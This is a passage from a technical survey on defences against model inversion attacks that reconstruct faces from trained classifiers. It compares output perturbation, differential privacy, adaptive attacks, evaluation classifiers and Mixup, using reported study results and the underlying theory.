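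The formal guarantee also explains little of the protection against BREP-MI. With $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is about 0.13. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1 and the radius is spread evenly over the 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, each value changes by less than a third of one step on a 0–255 scale. The guarantee therefore covers images that a person couldn't tell apart, and an attacker who recovers any of them has recovered the face. In this experiment the provider also returned the majority label without checking whether a certificate applied. The drop from 73% to 21% is therefore an observed effect on one attack, and Robust Privacy doesn't guarantee that other attacks will fail.

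### Getting round the output step

None of these defences protects against white-box attacks, because an attacker who has the parameters can run the model without the output step. Fang and colleagues consider them generally unsuitable for open-source models and models that run offline, such as the face classifier in a phone. The protection also ends if the parameters leak from a server, whereas protection from a retraining-based defence does not.

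Repeated queries threaten any defence that draws fresh random numbers for each answer. Zhuang and colleagues describe how an attacker could submit the same image to SSD many times, count the different answers and work out the original scores. They suggest computing the random seed from the image, so that the same image always gets the same answer. A special hash function could give slightly altered copies the same seed. They tested neither the attack nor the remedy. *Purifier* fixes in advance which training photographs get swapped labels, so repeating a query doesn't reveal the swap. LPA starts from a random change for each score vector, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether averaging several answers would weaken the defence.

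Robust Privacy should withstand repetition better. Repeating a query only adds votes, which bring the answer closer to the smoothed classifier's, not the original model's. Jin and colleagues report that at $\sigma=0.08$, raising the number of copies from 10 to 100 lowered attack success from 12% to 8% and raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6%. An attacker who repeated each query ten times against the 10-copy version would get roughly the answers of the 100-copy version, and so would probably do slightly worse than by asking once.

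Attackers can also train on the altered outputs. LPA is designed for this case, and Zhou and colleagues tested whether an informed attacker could clean the scores first by adding random noise or applying the softmax function again. Both made the attack less successful. Rounding might work better, because LPA changes the FaceScrub scores by only 0.0034 on average, but it would also erase small scores that the inversion network needs. Against SSD, the LOKT attack trained its substitutes on the altered labels and still reached 15.8% on FaceScrub.

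Jin and colleagues did not test Robust Privacy against LOKT, but another of their experiments suggests it could be vulnerable. They let an attacker train a copy of a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier from its labels alone. The copy lost accuracy only as the smoothed classifier did, and they concluded that Robust Privacy isn't designed to prevent copying. They treat copying as a separate threat, yet it is the first step of LOKT. An attacker who can make a good copy of a smoothed face classifier can run a white-box attack on the copy, where no majority vote hides the gradient. The adaptive attacks in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* don't show whether Robust Privacy resists LOKT, because they target only defences that change the training.

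## Relying only on differential privacy

The evidence for most of the defences above is that known attacks failed against them, and a better attack can overturn that evidence. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changing only the loss and step size of PPA raised its accuracy against a FaceScrub model with negative label smoothing from 10.5% to 69.2%. One response is to trust only a defence with a proof that covers every possible attack, including future ones. Differential privacy offers such a proof. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, call differentially private training the standard defence against models revealing individual training examples.

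### How private training works

A training method is differentially private if changing any one record in the dataset hardly affects the resulting model. The method has to involve randomness, so that each dataset can lead to many different models, some more probable than others. A method $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

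$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much more likely one record can make any outcome. The limit is a factor of 1.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=10$. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceptions, usually no more than one divided by the number of records.

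Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a photograph was in the training set. If we ignore $\delta$, studying a differentially private model can't raise the attacker's confidence above $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 73% at $\varepsilon=1$ but more than 99.99% at $\varepsilon=10$. The limit applies to anything computed from the model, so even a cleverer attack can't exceed it.

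For deep networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the defender draws a random batch that includes each record with probability $q$. The defender then computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch, which makes training slower, and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$. With $C=10$, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 10, while one of length 4 stays as it is. This step, called clipping, limits how far any single record can move the parameters. Finally, the defender adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and updates the model with the result:

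$$g=\sum_{z\in B}\mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta,z)\big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I),\qquad \mathrm{clip}_C(v)=\frac{v}{\max\{1,\lVert v\rVert/C\}} .$$

Here $B$ is the batch, $\ell$ is the training loss, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. Each step reveals a little more about the data, so the defender has to keep a running total of $\varepsilon$. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the approximation

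$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

for $T$ steps, although in practice defenders often use tighter numerical estimates. Doubling the noise halves $\varepsilon$, and training for four times as many steps doubles it.

### What the theorems promise about one record

Differential privacy is defined by whether a record's presence can be detected. Its protection against reconstruction follows from a theorem in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022). The attacker in this theorem has the model's parameters, knows the training algorithm and holds every training record except one. The attacker also has some idea of what the missing record might be, represented as a probability distribution.

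Let $\kappa$ be the chance that the attacker's best guess is close enough to the missing record before they see the model. If training satisfies differential privacy with $\delta=0$, the chance after they see it is at most

$$\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the missing record is a photograph of a car, and the attacker wants the four digits on its number plate. A blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.01%) of being right. Access to the model can raise that chance to at most 0.03% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 1.5% at $\varepsilon=5$. Above $\varepsilon=9.2$, the theorem's limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees no protection. If the attacker had already narrowed the plate down to ten candidates, the limit would reach 100% at $\varepsilon=2.3$.

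The protection a given $\varepsilon$ provides depends on what the attacker already knows. Balle and colleagues proved that a large $\varepsilon$ can be enough to protect a record if the record consists of many numbers and the attacker knows almost nothing about them. A model inversion attacker knows more, because a generator trained on public faces rules out most arrangements of pixels.

Hayes and colleagues derived a tighter limit from the settings of DP-SGD and built an attack that comes close to it. In one test, with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 4, the attacker had to pick the training image out of ten candidates. The limit on the attacker's success was about 20% when each step used 1% of the data and about 35% when it used 99%. Two models with the same $\varepsilon$ can therefore have quite different risks of reconstruction.

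Bourne and Allison limit the attacker's average error instead of the chance of success. They compare the attacker with someone who ignores the model and always guesses the average image. A ratio $\rho$ of 1 means that the model gives the attacker no advantage, and lower values mean better reconstructions. Apart from a correction for the finite precision of digital images, the bound is

$$\rho^2\;\ge\;\frac{m}{2\pi e\,V}\;2^{\,2(h-\gamma)/m},$$

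where $m$ is the number of values in the image and $V$ is their total variance. The entropy $h$ measures how unpredictable the images are to someone who knows the whole population they come from. The leakage $\gamma$ is the number of bits that training reveals about the record, and the defender can calculate an upper limit on it before training starts. In practice, Bourne and Allison apply the bound to small blocks of the image, because it is weak for whole images.

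On CelebA, they proved a ratio of at least 0.51 at $\varepsilon=16$, with a test accuracy of 96.1%, one point below ordinary training. (CelebA also has labels for attributes such as glasses, so this may not be accuracy at recognising people.) Unlike the older guarantees that Torp and colleagues undermined with their pixel-deletion experiment, the bound holds for attackers who fill in gaps with a generator. But it is an average over the population, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's photographs much more accurately. The proof also assumes that the training records are independent, which is doubtful when many of them show the same person.

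### One person with many photographs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model, while a model inversion attack recovers features that the records of a class share. The features shared by many photographs of a person hardly depend on any one photograph. A model can therefore be differentially private and still reveal a recognisable likeness of that person.

If a woman called Anna appears in 30 of the training photographs, about the average in the usual CelebA experiments, the attacker in Balle and colleagues' theorem already holds 29 of them, and the theorem limits how much more the model can reveal about the thirtieth. A model inversion attacker has none of Anna's photographs and wants to know what she looks like, which any of the 29 would show. Balle and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on a whole class reconstructs no individual record but can still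 violate privacy when each class is a person.

Differential privacy can give each of Anna's photographs a strong guarantee and still fail to protect Anna. Suppose someone measures the width of her nose in each of her 30 photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and publishes the average. Replacing one photograph can change the average by at most 1/30, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1/30 is enough for $\varepsilon=1$. The published figure is then typically off by only 0.03, so anyone can closely estimate the width of Anna's nose.

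Defenders of differential privacy usually accept that an analysis may reveal facts about a group. For example, a medical study that links smoking to cancer reveals something about every smoker, whether or not they took part. In a face classifier, though, each group is a single person, so any fact revealed about the group is about that person.

This objection is stronger when each person has more records. If $\delta$ is zero, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record implies a guarantee of $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records. For Anna's 30 photographs, $\varepsilon=1$ becomes 30, which allows the probability of a given training output to change by a factor of up to about ten trillion. But $\varepsilon=0.1$ becomes 3, which allows a factor of only about 20, so a very strict guarantee for each photograph also gives Anna some protection.

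### Guarantees for a whole person

Privacy can instead be defined per person. *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xu, Collins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes example-level privacy, where the two datasets differ in one image, from user-level privacy, where they may differ in everything one person contributed. Under the user-level definition, replacing all of Anna's photographs could change the average width of her nose by as much as 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1 and hides the measurement completely.

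This answers the objection, but a classifier that recognises Anna can't satisfy a strict version of the guarantee. Suppose "person 12" is Anna's label in a classifier for 1,000 people, and a second model is trained the same way but with a stranger's photographs under that label. The second model would label a new photograph of Anna "person 12" about once in 1,000 times. Differential privacy limits the first model to doing so at most $e^{\varepsilon}/1000$ of the time, plus $\delta$. That is 0.3% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 5.5% at $\varepsilon=4$. The definition doesn't allow the model to recognise her every time until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 6.9.

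The same limit applies to attack accuracy. If the target model had not been trained on Anna's photographs, an evaluation classifier with 1,000 labels would label the reconstruction as Anna about once in 1,000 times. Training on her photographs can raise that probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/1000 + \delta$. A user-level guarantee strict enough to rule out high attack accuracy also prevents the model from recognising people accurately.

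Xu and colleagues avoid the conflict by not releasing the part of the network that identifies people. Their model has a backbone, which turns a photograph into a short list of numbers called an embedding, and a last layer with a set of weights for each person. In every training round, the defender randomly divides the people in the sample into groups. For each group, the defender trains a copy of the backbone and a new last layer on that group's photographs. The defender then discards the last layers, clips each group's changes to the backbone, sums them with noise and uses the result to update the shared backbone.

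Omitting the last layer also keeps the noise manageable. With a million people and embeddings of 128 numbers, that layer would have 128 million weights. Each person directly affects only a few of them, but DP-SGD would have to add noise to all of them.

A system built on such a backbone can recognise someone by comparing the embedding of a new photograph with that of a reference photograph. The backbone doesn't output a score for each person, so an attacker who obtains it cannot run the standard attack, which maximises that score. The reference photographs or their embeddings need separate protection, because the differential privacy guarantee covers only the people whose images were used to train the backbone.

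Xu and colleagues report that $\varepsilon$ can be kept below 4 with at most a 5% loss in performance, provided millions of people contribute data. The largest face dataset they list has about 99,000 identities. An organisation with photographs of 1,000 employees could not train such a backbone on its own data, but it could use one that someone else had trained.

### Private training under attack

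Zhang and colleagues tested differential privacy in 2019, when they introduced the generator-based attack, and concluded that it was "of little avail". They couldn't train useful face classifiers with a privacy guarantee, so they used handwritten digits. Even at $\varepsilon=0.1$, their attack did better than a control that used only public data. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 sometimes helped the attacker. They suggested that a model prevented from learning individual images may better learn the general features of a class, which the attack recovers.

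This experiment illustrates the objection but is weak evidence about faces. The private data were 34,265 images of five digits, or nearly 7,000 per class, so a guarantee for one image put no meaningful limit on what the model revealed about a whole class. With 30 photographs per person, $\varepsilon=0.1$ is a much stricter requirement. By the calculation above, a classifier for 1,000 people that met it could recognise each of them only about 2% of the time. At such low values of $\varepsilon$, the definition itself rules out an accurate face classifier, although Zhang and colleagues attributed their failure to train private ones to the complexity of the task.

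Jin and colleagues attacked face classifiers trained with DP-SGD in the same BREP-MI test they used for Robust Privacy. With the least noise they tried, a multiplier of 0.01, the model kept 97.3% accuracy and attack success fell from 73% to 44%. Attack success fell to 17% only in the setting where accuracy dropped to 61.7%.

These models have no useful privacy guarantee. Their values of $\varepsilon$ range from 3.25 million, with the most noise, to 115 million, with the least. Jin and colleagues set the clipping length to 10, so at a multiplier of 0.01 the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 0.1. One photograph can move the sum of the gradients by 100 times as much, so someone who saw the updates could easily tell whether the photograph was used.

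An $\varepsilon$ of 3.25 million is too large to rule out anything. An attacker who guessed each of the 12,288 values in a small colour image at random, from 256 possible levels, would reproduce a given photograph exactly with a probability $\kappa$ of about $e^{-68{,}000}$. Balle and colleagues' limit on the probability of reconstruction, $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$, reaches 100% for this attacker once $\varepsilon$ passes about 68,000, so at 3.25 million it would allow perfect reconstruction by someone who didn't know that the picture showed a face.

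Attack success did drop from 73% to 44%, but this was measured with a single attack, which is the same kind of evidence as for the other defences. Someone who trusts only proofs can't count it in favour of differential privacy. The drop also may not hold against a stronger attack, and none of the 13 kinds of model tested in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* was trained with DP-SGD.

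Jin and colleagues think the poor trade-off is inherent in DP-SGD, because it reduces what the model memorises about individual records, while the attack exploits how the model's outputs change with the input. They add that networks of this size often become useless at small values of $\varepsilon$. However, they used batches of only 64 images, so their comparison may underrate private training. Xu and colleagues point out that successful private training often relies on large batches and a network already trained on public data.

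Later work with pre-trained networks did much better on easier tasks. Hayes and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and used DP-SGD to fine-tune only its last layer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 61.88% at $\varepsilon=1$, 89.09% at $\varepsilon=10$ and 91.27% at $\varepsilon=100$, compared with 93.91% without privacy. Bourne and Allison lost even less accuracy on CelebA at $\varepsilon=16$. Both papers tested attacks that reconstruct one record, but neither ran a model inversion attack on a person's class. If each person had 30 photographs, $\varepsilon=16$ for one photograph would become $\varepsilon=480$ for the person, far too high to limit what the model reveals about their face.

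## Whether a low attack score means that less is leaked

Attack accuracy is a lower limit on how much a model leaks. A successful reconstruction proves that the model leaks, but a failed one may only mean that this attack missed information the model holds. A better attack may score higher, and the current score doesn't indicate how much higher.

Researchers who study adversarial examples met the same problem some years earlier. Attackers in that field also follow a model's gradient, but to find a small change to an image that causes a wrong prediction. Many defences seemed to work because they disturbed the gradient and the usual attack got stuck. The weakness remained, and attackers could exploit it with an adaptive attack, which is one adjusted to the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this failure in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues returned to it in 2020.

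Adaptive attacks are still uncommon in model inversion research. Smith, Torp and Breuer point out in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) that researchers usually run PPA with its published settings, even against defences that change the gradients PPA relies on. However, Liu and Chen tested attackers who knew about Trap-MID's trapdoors, and *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* tested one who knew about the erased patches. Struppek and colleagues also tried other losses and step sizes against their defence, negative label smoothing, but never combined a new loss with a larger step. They left open whether attackers could adapt to it.

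### Attacks adapted to the defence

Smith and colleagues tested 13 kinds of model: nine with a defence, three trained with common techniques not designed as defences, and one undefended. They attacked each kind with three versions of PPA, on two datasets (FaceScrub and CelebA) and two architectures, for a total of 156 combinations. Two versions differ from standard PPA only in their loss and step size. The generator and the target models stayed the same, so any rise in attack accuracy comes from a better search.

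These are the results for ResNet-152. The adapted figure is the highest of the three versions. AT-AT, an experimental method from the same researchers, deliberately trains a model to rely on non-robust features.

| Training | FaceScrub test accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack | CelebA test accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
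| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 53.7% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
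| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 81.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 25.6% | 66.8% |

An adapted version of PPA beat the standard one for 25 of the 26 pairs of model and dataset on this architecture. On FaceScrub, the Trap-MID model leaked more under the adapted attack than the undefended model did under the standard one. It is fairer to compare both models under the adapted attack, which also raised the undefended model's attack score, to 96.9%. By that comparison, Trap-MID's benefit on FaceScrub shrank from 42 points to less than 10, and that of negative label smoothing from 72 to 28. TL-DMI kept 51 of its 67 points and MID kept 38 of 43, so the standard attack had overstated the benefit of some defences much more than others.

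The faces also moved closer to the real photographs as measured by FaceNet, so the evaluation classifier alone does not explain the extra successes. For negative label smoothing on FaceScrub, the average distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796, about the same as the 0.806 for the undefended model under standard PPA.

On CelebA, however, the adapted attack scored barely higher than the standard one against negative label smoothing. The score against the undefended model rose by almost 24 points, which made the defence look better than before. The defence may really protect the model here, or the two adapted versions of the attack may have failed again. The defence did much worse on a DenseNet-169 trained on the same dataset, where the adapted attack reached 61.1%, compared with 67.4% against the undefended model.

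Looking at the gradients isn't enough to tell whether a model leaks. Smith and colleagues mapped the gradient at each pixel during standard PPA. For negative label smoothing on FaceScrub, the maps traced the eyes, nose and mouth, although the attack nearly always failed. For Trap-MID, the maps were sparse and looked much less like a face, yet the adapted attack succeeded 87.3% of the time.

The same two changes did not improve every attack. With IF-GMI on FaceScrub, they raised attack accuracy for only three of the 13 models. Accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2% against negative label smoothing, and by a few points against RoLSS and its variant with scaled connections. Against the undefended model, the changes lowered IF-GMI's accuracy from 97.6% to 90.8% at best. But unmodified IF-GMI was already stronger than adapted PPA against some defences, reaching 93.5% against BiDO and 77.4% against MIDRE.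 An attacker has to try different attacks and settings to find which work best against a given model.

### The evaluation classifier

Attack accuracy also depends on the evaluation classifier, which is usually an Inception-v3 network in high-resolution studies. Like the target model, this classifier may rely partly on non-robust features, so a reconstruction that has those features can be counted as a success even if it does not look like the person, while a good likeness can be counted as a failure because it lacks them.

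Smith and colleagues trained a second Inception-v3 network with adversarial training, which teaches a network to label images correctly even when they have been altered to mislead it. Such a network depends more on visible features. They then scored the same saved reconstructions with both the standard classifier and this robust one. For one target model that had also gone through adversarial training, attack accuracy was 43.0% with the standard classifier and 90.1% with the robust one.

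For the undefended model, the attack score fell instead, from 82.3% with the standard classifier to 46.3% with the robust one. The robust classifier is a little less accurate on real photographs (93.3% compared with 96.9%), which is far too small a gap to explain a drop of 36 points. Many of the faces recovered from the undefended model presumably contained patterns that only a conventionally trained network picks up.

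Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier as ground truth, but they conclude that the usual score understates leakage from models that rely on visible features. FaceNet distances partly support this. A model with milder adversarial training had an average distance of 0.758, smaller than the undefended model's 0.806, even though the standard classifier gave it a lower score. But the model whose score rose from 43.0% to 90.1% had a distance of 0.849, so its reconstructions were slightly less faithful than the undefended model's. The robust classifier may give higher scores to faces reconstructed from models trained the same way it was.

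Changing the classifier can also eliminate a defence's measured benefit. With the robust classifier, the attack scores under standard PPA on FaceScrub were 49.4% for BiDO and 47.0% for RoLSS, both slightly higher than for the undefended model.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), whose group had proposed TL-DMI, argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that the standard classifier greatly overstates leakage. They replaced it with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images and text, and asked whether each reconstructed face showed the same person as four real photographs of the target. For PPA against a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy was 86.84% with the standard classifier and 30.26% with Gemini. The standard classifier accepted 90.88% of the faces that Gemini accepted, but also 85.09% of those that Gemini rejected, so it hardly distinguished the two.

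Ho and colleagues think many reconstructions work like adversarial examples. On their account, the attacker optimises the face to score highly on the target model, and the evaluation classifier also wrongly labels it as the target because both networks learned the same task from the same data. As a control, they assigned random FaceScrub names to photographs of strangers. The standard classifier gave the assigned name to 0.94% of the strangers, but it gave the intended name to 89.04% of the reconstructions that had failed the identity check in an attack on a ResNet-18. The control is weaker than it looks because a rejected reconstruction may still share the target's hair, age and face shape, which a random stranger usually doesn't.

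The researchers also compared Gemini's judgements with people's. Four participants judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the faces that people accepted. Of the faces people rejected, Gemini accepted 22.88% in one comparison and 15.13% in another, while the standard classifier accepted 43.70%. Gemini is evidently the better substitute for a human judge, although the comparison excluded the 85 reconstructions on which participants were divided.

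Changing the judge also changed the ranking of defences. These are their results for ResNet-101 on FaceScrub, under standard PPA:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, standard classifier | Attack accuracy, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.86% | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| TL-DMI | 92.51% | 34.17% | 25.09% |
| RoLSS | 92.98% | 43.47% | 19.46% |
| Two-stage skip removal | 94.16% | 42.52% | 18.44% |
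| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 16.56% | 10.54% |

TL-DMI lowered attack accuracy by about 50 points when measured with the standard evaluation classifier, but by less than four when measured with Gemini. Ho and colleagues suggest that patterns which fool a TL-DMI model transfer poorly to the evaluation classifier, because the model's early layers come from a public network, while the classifier learned all its layers from the private photographs. If so, much of TL-DMI's apparent protection is a drop in false successes, and the attack still produces almost as many real likenesses as before.

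### The same defence in different studies

Studies report different results even when they use the same attack, dataset, architecture and type of evaluation classifier. The next table compares three studies of standard PPA against ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. Each cell gives attack accuracy, with the model's test accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | Struppek and colleagues | Torp and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
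|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% (94.9%) | 88.2% (95.8%) | 85.9% (96.4%) |
| Negative label smoothing | 14.3% (91.5%) | 16.0% (90.6%) | 16.0% (92.2%) |
| MID | 92.0% (91.1%) | 39.1% (95.0%) | – |
| BiDO | 45.4% (87.1%) | 78.0% (92.8%) | 49.4% (92.5%) |
| TL-DMI | – | 19.0% (91.1%) | 25.9% (91.7%) |
| Trap-MID | – | 40.1% (92.6%) | 70.4% (93.1%) |

The three studies agree closely on negative label smoothing, which has a single main setting, and the first two used the same code base for the attack. The studies disagree sharply on MID and BiDO. Struppek and colleagues found that BiDO protects and MID does almost nothing, while Torp and colleagues found that MID protects much better than BiDO. Different defence strengths can explain part of this, since the first BiDO model lost almost eight points of test accuracy and the second only three. They can't explain all of it, because attack accuracy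 differs by almost 29 points between the BiDO models in the last two columns, which have nearly the same test accuracy.

For Trap-MID, different settings are a likely cause. Torp and colleagues used a fainter trigger and gave the trapdoors more weight in training, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the original paper's settings.

Changing the architecture within one study can matter as much. When Torp and colleagues replaced ResNet-152 with the smaller ResNet-18, PPA's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 64.9% against negative label smoothing and from 40.1% to 73.5% against Trap-MID. Agreement between studies can also be misleading, because they may have tested the same model. Smith and colleagues reused many of the models that Torp and colleagues had trained, including the MID model for which both papers report 39.1%.

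### Mixup

Mixup is a good test case because two studies published within about a month of each other seem to contradict one another. It is a standard technique for helping models generalise, introduced in *mixup* (2017), and was not designed for privacy. In training, each image is a blend of two photographs $x_i$ and $x_j$, and the label is a blend of their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,\qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha).$$

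If the image is 70% Anna and 30% Ben, the correct answer is 0.7 for Anna and 0.3 for Ben. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mixing. When it is close to zero, nearly every blend is almost entirely one photograph. At $\alpha=1$, which *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) gives as the default, every proportion is equally likely. Higher values make nearly equal mixtures more common.

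In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that Mixup with $\alpha=2.5$ cut PPA's accuracy against a FaceScrub ResNet-152 from 85.93% to 10.93%, while test accuracy fell only from 96.39% to 94.64%. Across two datasets, two architectures and two attacks, Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy of the defences compared in seven of eight settings. Blended labels alone don't explain the drop, because positive label smoothing also softens the labels but left attack accuracy at 86.27%. Zhang and colleagues found that the attacker's gradients were smaller than against an undefended model and that the search ended farther from the target person. They used PPA with its default loss throughout.

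The October retest by Smith and colleagues used $\alpha=0.4$. On FaceScrub, standard PPA reached 48.8% against the Mixup model and adapted PPA reached 90.6%, six points below its score against the undefended model. On CelebA that gap was less than three points. At this strength, Mixup scored low under the standard attack mostly because the attack's search failed. *Confidently Wrong*, the November paper, doesn't cite the retest.

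Mixing is much weaker at $\alpha=0.4$ than at $\alpha=2.5$. Under the Beta distribution, the fainter photograph makes up less than 10% of the image in nearly half of all blends at $\alpha=0.4$, in 20% at $\alpha=1$, and in about 3% at $\alpha=2.5$. Its average share is 16% at 0.4 and 33% at 2.5. Smith and colleagues found that the weaker mixing raised test accuracy by almost three points, while Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger mixing lowered it by just under two. The stronger mixing may well protect better, but the studies trained their models separately, so the gap between 48.8% and 10.93% can't be attributed to $\alpha$ alone.

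Neither study has tested adapted PPA against a model trained with $\alpha=2.5$, which would settle the question. The 10.93% was measured with standard PPA, so it is weak evidence that the model leaks little. Negative label smoothing had an equally low score on FaceScrub before the attack was changed. Small gradients are also the kind of obstacle that a different loss and a larger step can overcome.

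Zhang and colleagues' second attack, PPDG-MI, scored 12.34%, little better than PPA. It isn't an independent check on PPA's result, because it fine-tunes its generator on the faces that PPA's search finds, even if they are the wrong ones.

Strong mixing may change more than the search. Zhang and colleagues compared the features that the network computes just before its last layer. With Mixup, the average distance between photographs of the same person rose from 0.10 to 0.20, and the distance between different people fell from 0.48 to 0.37. A model that separates people less sharply may give an attacker less to recover. Running the adapted attack on models trained at several values of $\alpha$ would test this.

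### What a sound test requires

A test of a defence should give the attacker as much freedom as a real one has. Researchers should change several settings together, try more than one attack and report the strongest result for each model. They should run the same attacks on the undefended model, or a stronger attack will look like a weaker defence. They should also score the images with classifiers trained in different ways, and have people look at a sample. Because results vary so much between studies, each defence should be tested at several strengths and over several training runs, with test accuracy reported for each. Even then, a low score is only a lower limit on what is leaked, because the two adapted versions of PPA are simple, and Smith and colleagues expect better ones to find more.

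No study yet meets all these conditions, but the retest provisionally indicates which defences still help. TL-DMI lowered the adapted attack's accuracy by 18 to 51 points in all four combinations of dataset and architecture, but it also lowered test accuracy by three to seven points. The doubt about TL-DMI comes from Gemini's evaluation of its reconstructions, and nobody has yet used Gemini to evaluate the adapted attack's images. MIDRE lowered the adapted attack's accuracy by 26 to 47 points in all four combinations. However, it lowered test accuracy on CelebA by 9 points on one architecture and 16 on the other, and IF-GMI succeeded against it more often than adapted PPA did on FaceScrub.

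The other defences are less dependable. MID still helped on FaceScrub, but on CelebA the ResNet-152 with MID leaked more under the adapted attack than the undefended model did. Attack accuracy against RoLSS was very low on CelebA, but its model recognised only 53.7% of test photographs, and less accurate models are usually harder to invert. BiDO, Trap-MID and weak Mixup gave little protection on FaceScrub once the attack changed.

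AT-AT held up best. The adapted attack never exceeded 11% against it in the four combinations, and test accuracy stayed within three points of the undefended model's. Zhang and colleagues had less success when they trained AT-AT models themselves. Standard PPA reached 20.69% on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, and 56.37% on CelebA with DenseNet-121, compared with 65.07% for the undefended model. AT-AT also protects a model by making it easy to fool with tiny changes to an image, and Smith and colleagues regard it as an experimental tool rather than a defence to deploy.

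## Whether protection must be paid for in accuracy or robustness

A defence that reduces leakage may also make the model less useful. In their 2019 paper on the generator-based attack, Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the better a model predicts, the easier it is to invert. Their theorem seems to make this trade-off unavoidable.

### The predictive-power theorem

The theorem divides an input into a sensitive part $X_s$ and a non-sensitive part $x_{ns}$ that the attacker already knows, such as the background of a photograph. The predictive power of the sensitive part is how much it improves the model's prediction of the correct label $y$:

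$$U_f(x_{ns},y)=\mathbb{E}_{X_s\sim p(X_s\mid y,x_{ns})}\big[\log p_f(y\mid X_s,x_{ns})-\log p_f(y\mid x_{ns})\big].$$

If the attacker knows nothing in advance, the whole photograph is sensitive. Suppose a model for 1,000 people gives Anna's label a probability of 0.9 on her own photographs and 0.001 on average over faces in general. Its predictive power for Anna is $\log(0.9/0.001)$, or 6.8. If it gave her label a probability of only 0.5 on her own photographs, its predictive power for her would be 6.2.

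The attacker combines the model's predictions with general knowledge of faces, using Bayes' rule:

$$p_f(x_s\mid y,x_{ns})=\frac{p_f(y\mid x_s,x_{ns})\,p(x_s\mid x_{ns})}{p_f(y\mid x_{ns})}.$$

Zhang and colleagues score the attack by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_f$ between this distribution and the true distribution of Anna's features. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, everything the models share cancels out, which leaves

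$$D_{f_1}-D_{f_2}=U_{f_2}-U_{f_1}.$$

The attacker therefore always gets a more accurate distribution from the model with more predictive power. In the example, the attacker's divergence is 0.6 lower with the first model.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows how faces are distributed in general, which public photographs reveal only approximately. It also assumes that the attacker can work out the whole distribution and treats the model's probabilities as correct. A real attack searches for a few faces and may get stuck before finding them.

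Even under these assumptions, the theorem only ranks pairs of models and doesn't set a minimum leakage for a given test accuracy. Predictive power also depends on confidence, so two models that always name the right person can differ in predictive power. The divergence counts all information equally, whether it concerns the shape of a nose or a pixel pattern that nobody can see. An attacker who recovered only invisible patterns would score well by this measure without learning what Anna looks like.

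Zhang and colleagues tested the link between predictive power and vulnerability to inversion by varying the number of training images per class and by adding dropout or batch normalisation. The attack generally worked better on models with more predictive power. Yeom and colleagues argued in 2018 that overfitting, which lowers predictive power on new data, makes inversion easier. But their attacker already knows how features and labels are related in the population and wants to recover the features of a particular training set, whereas the attacker in the 2019 theorem is trying to learn that relationship.

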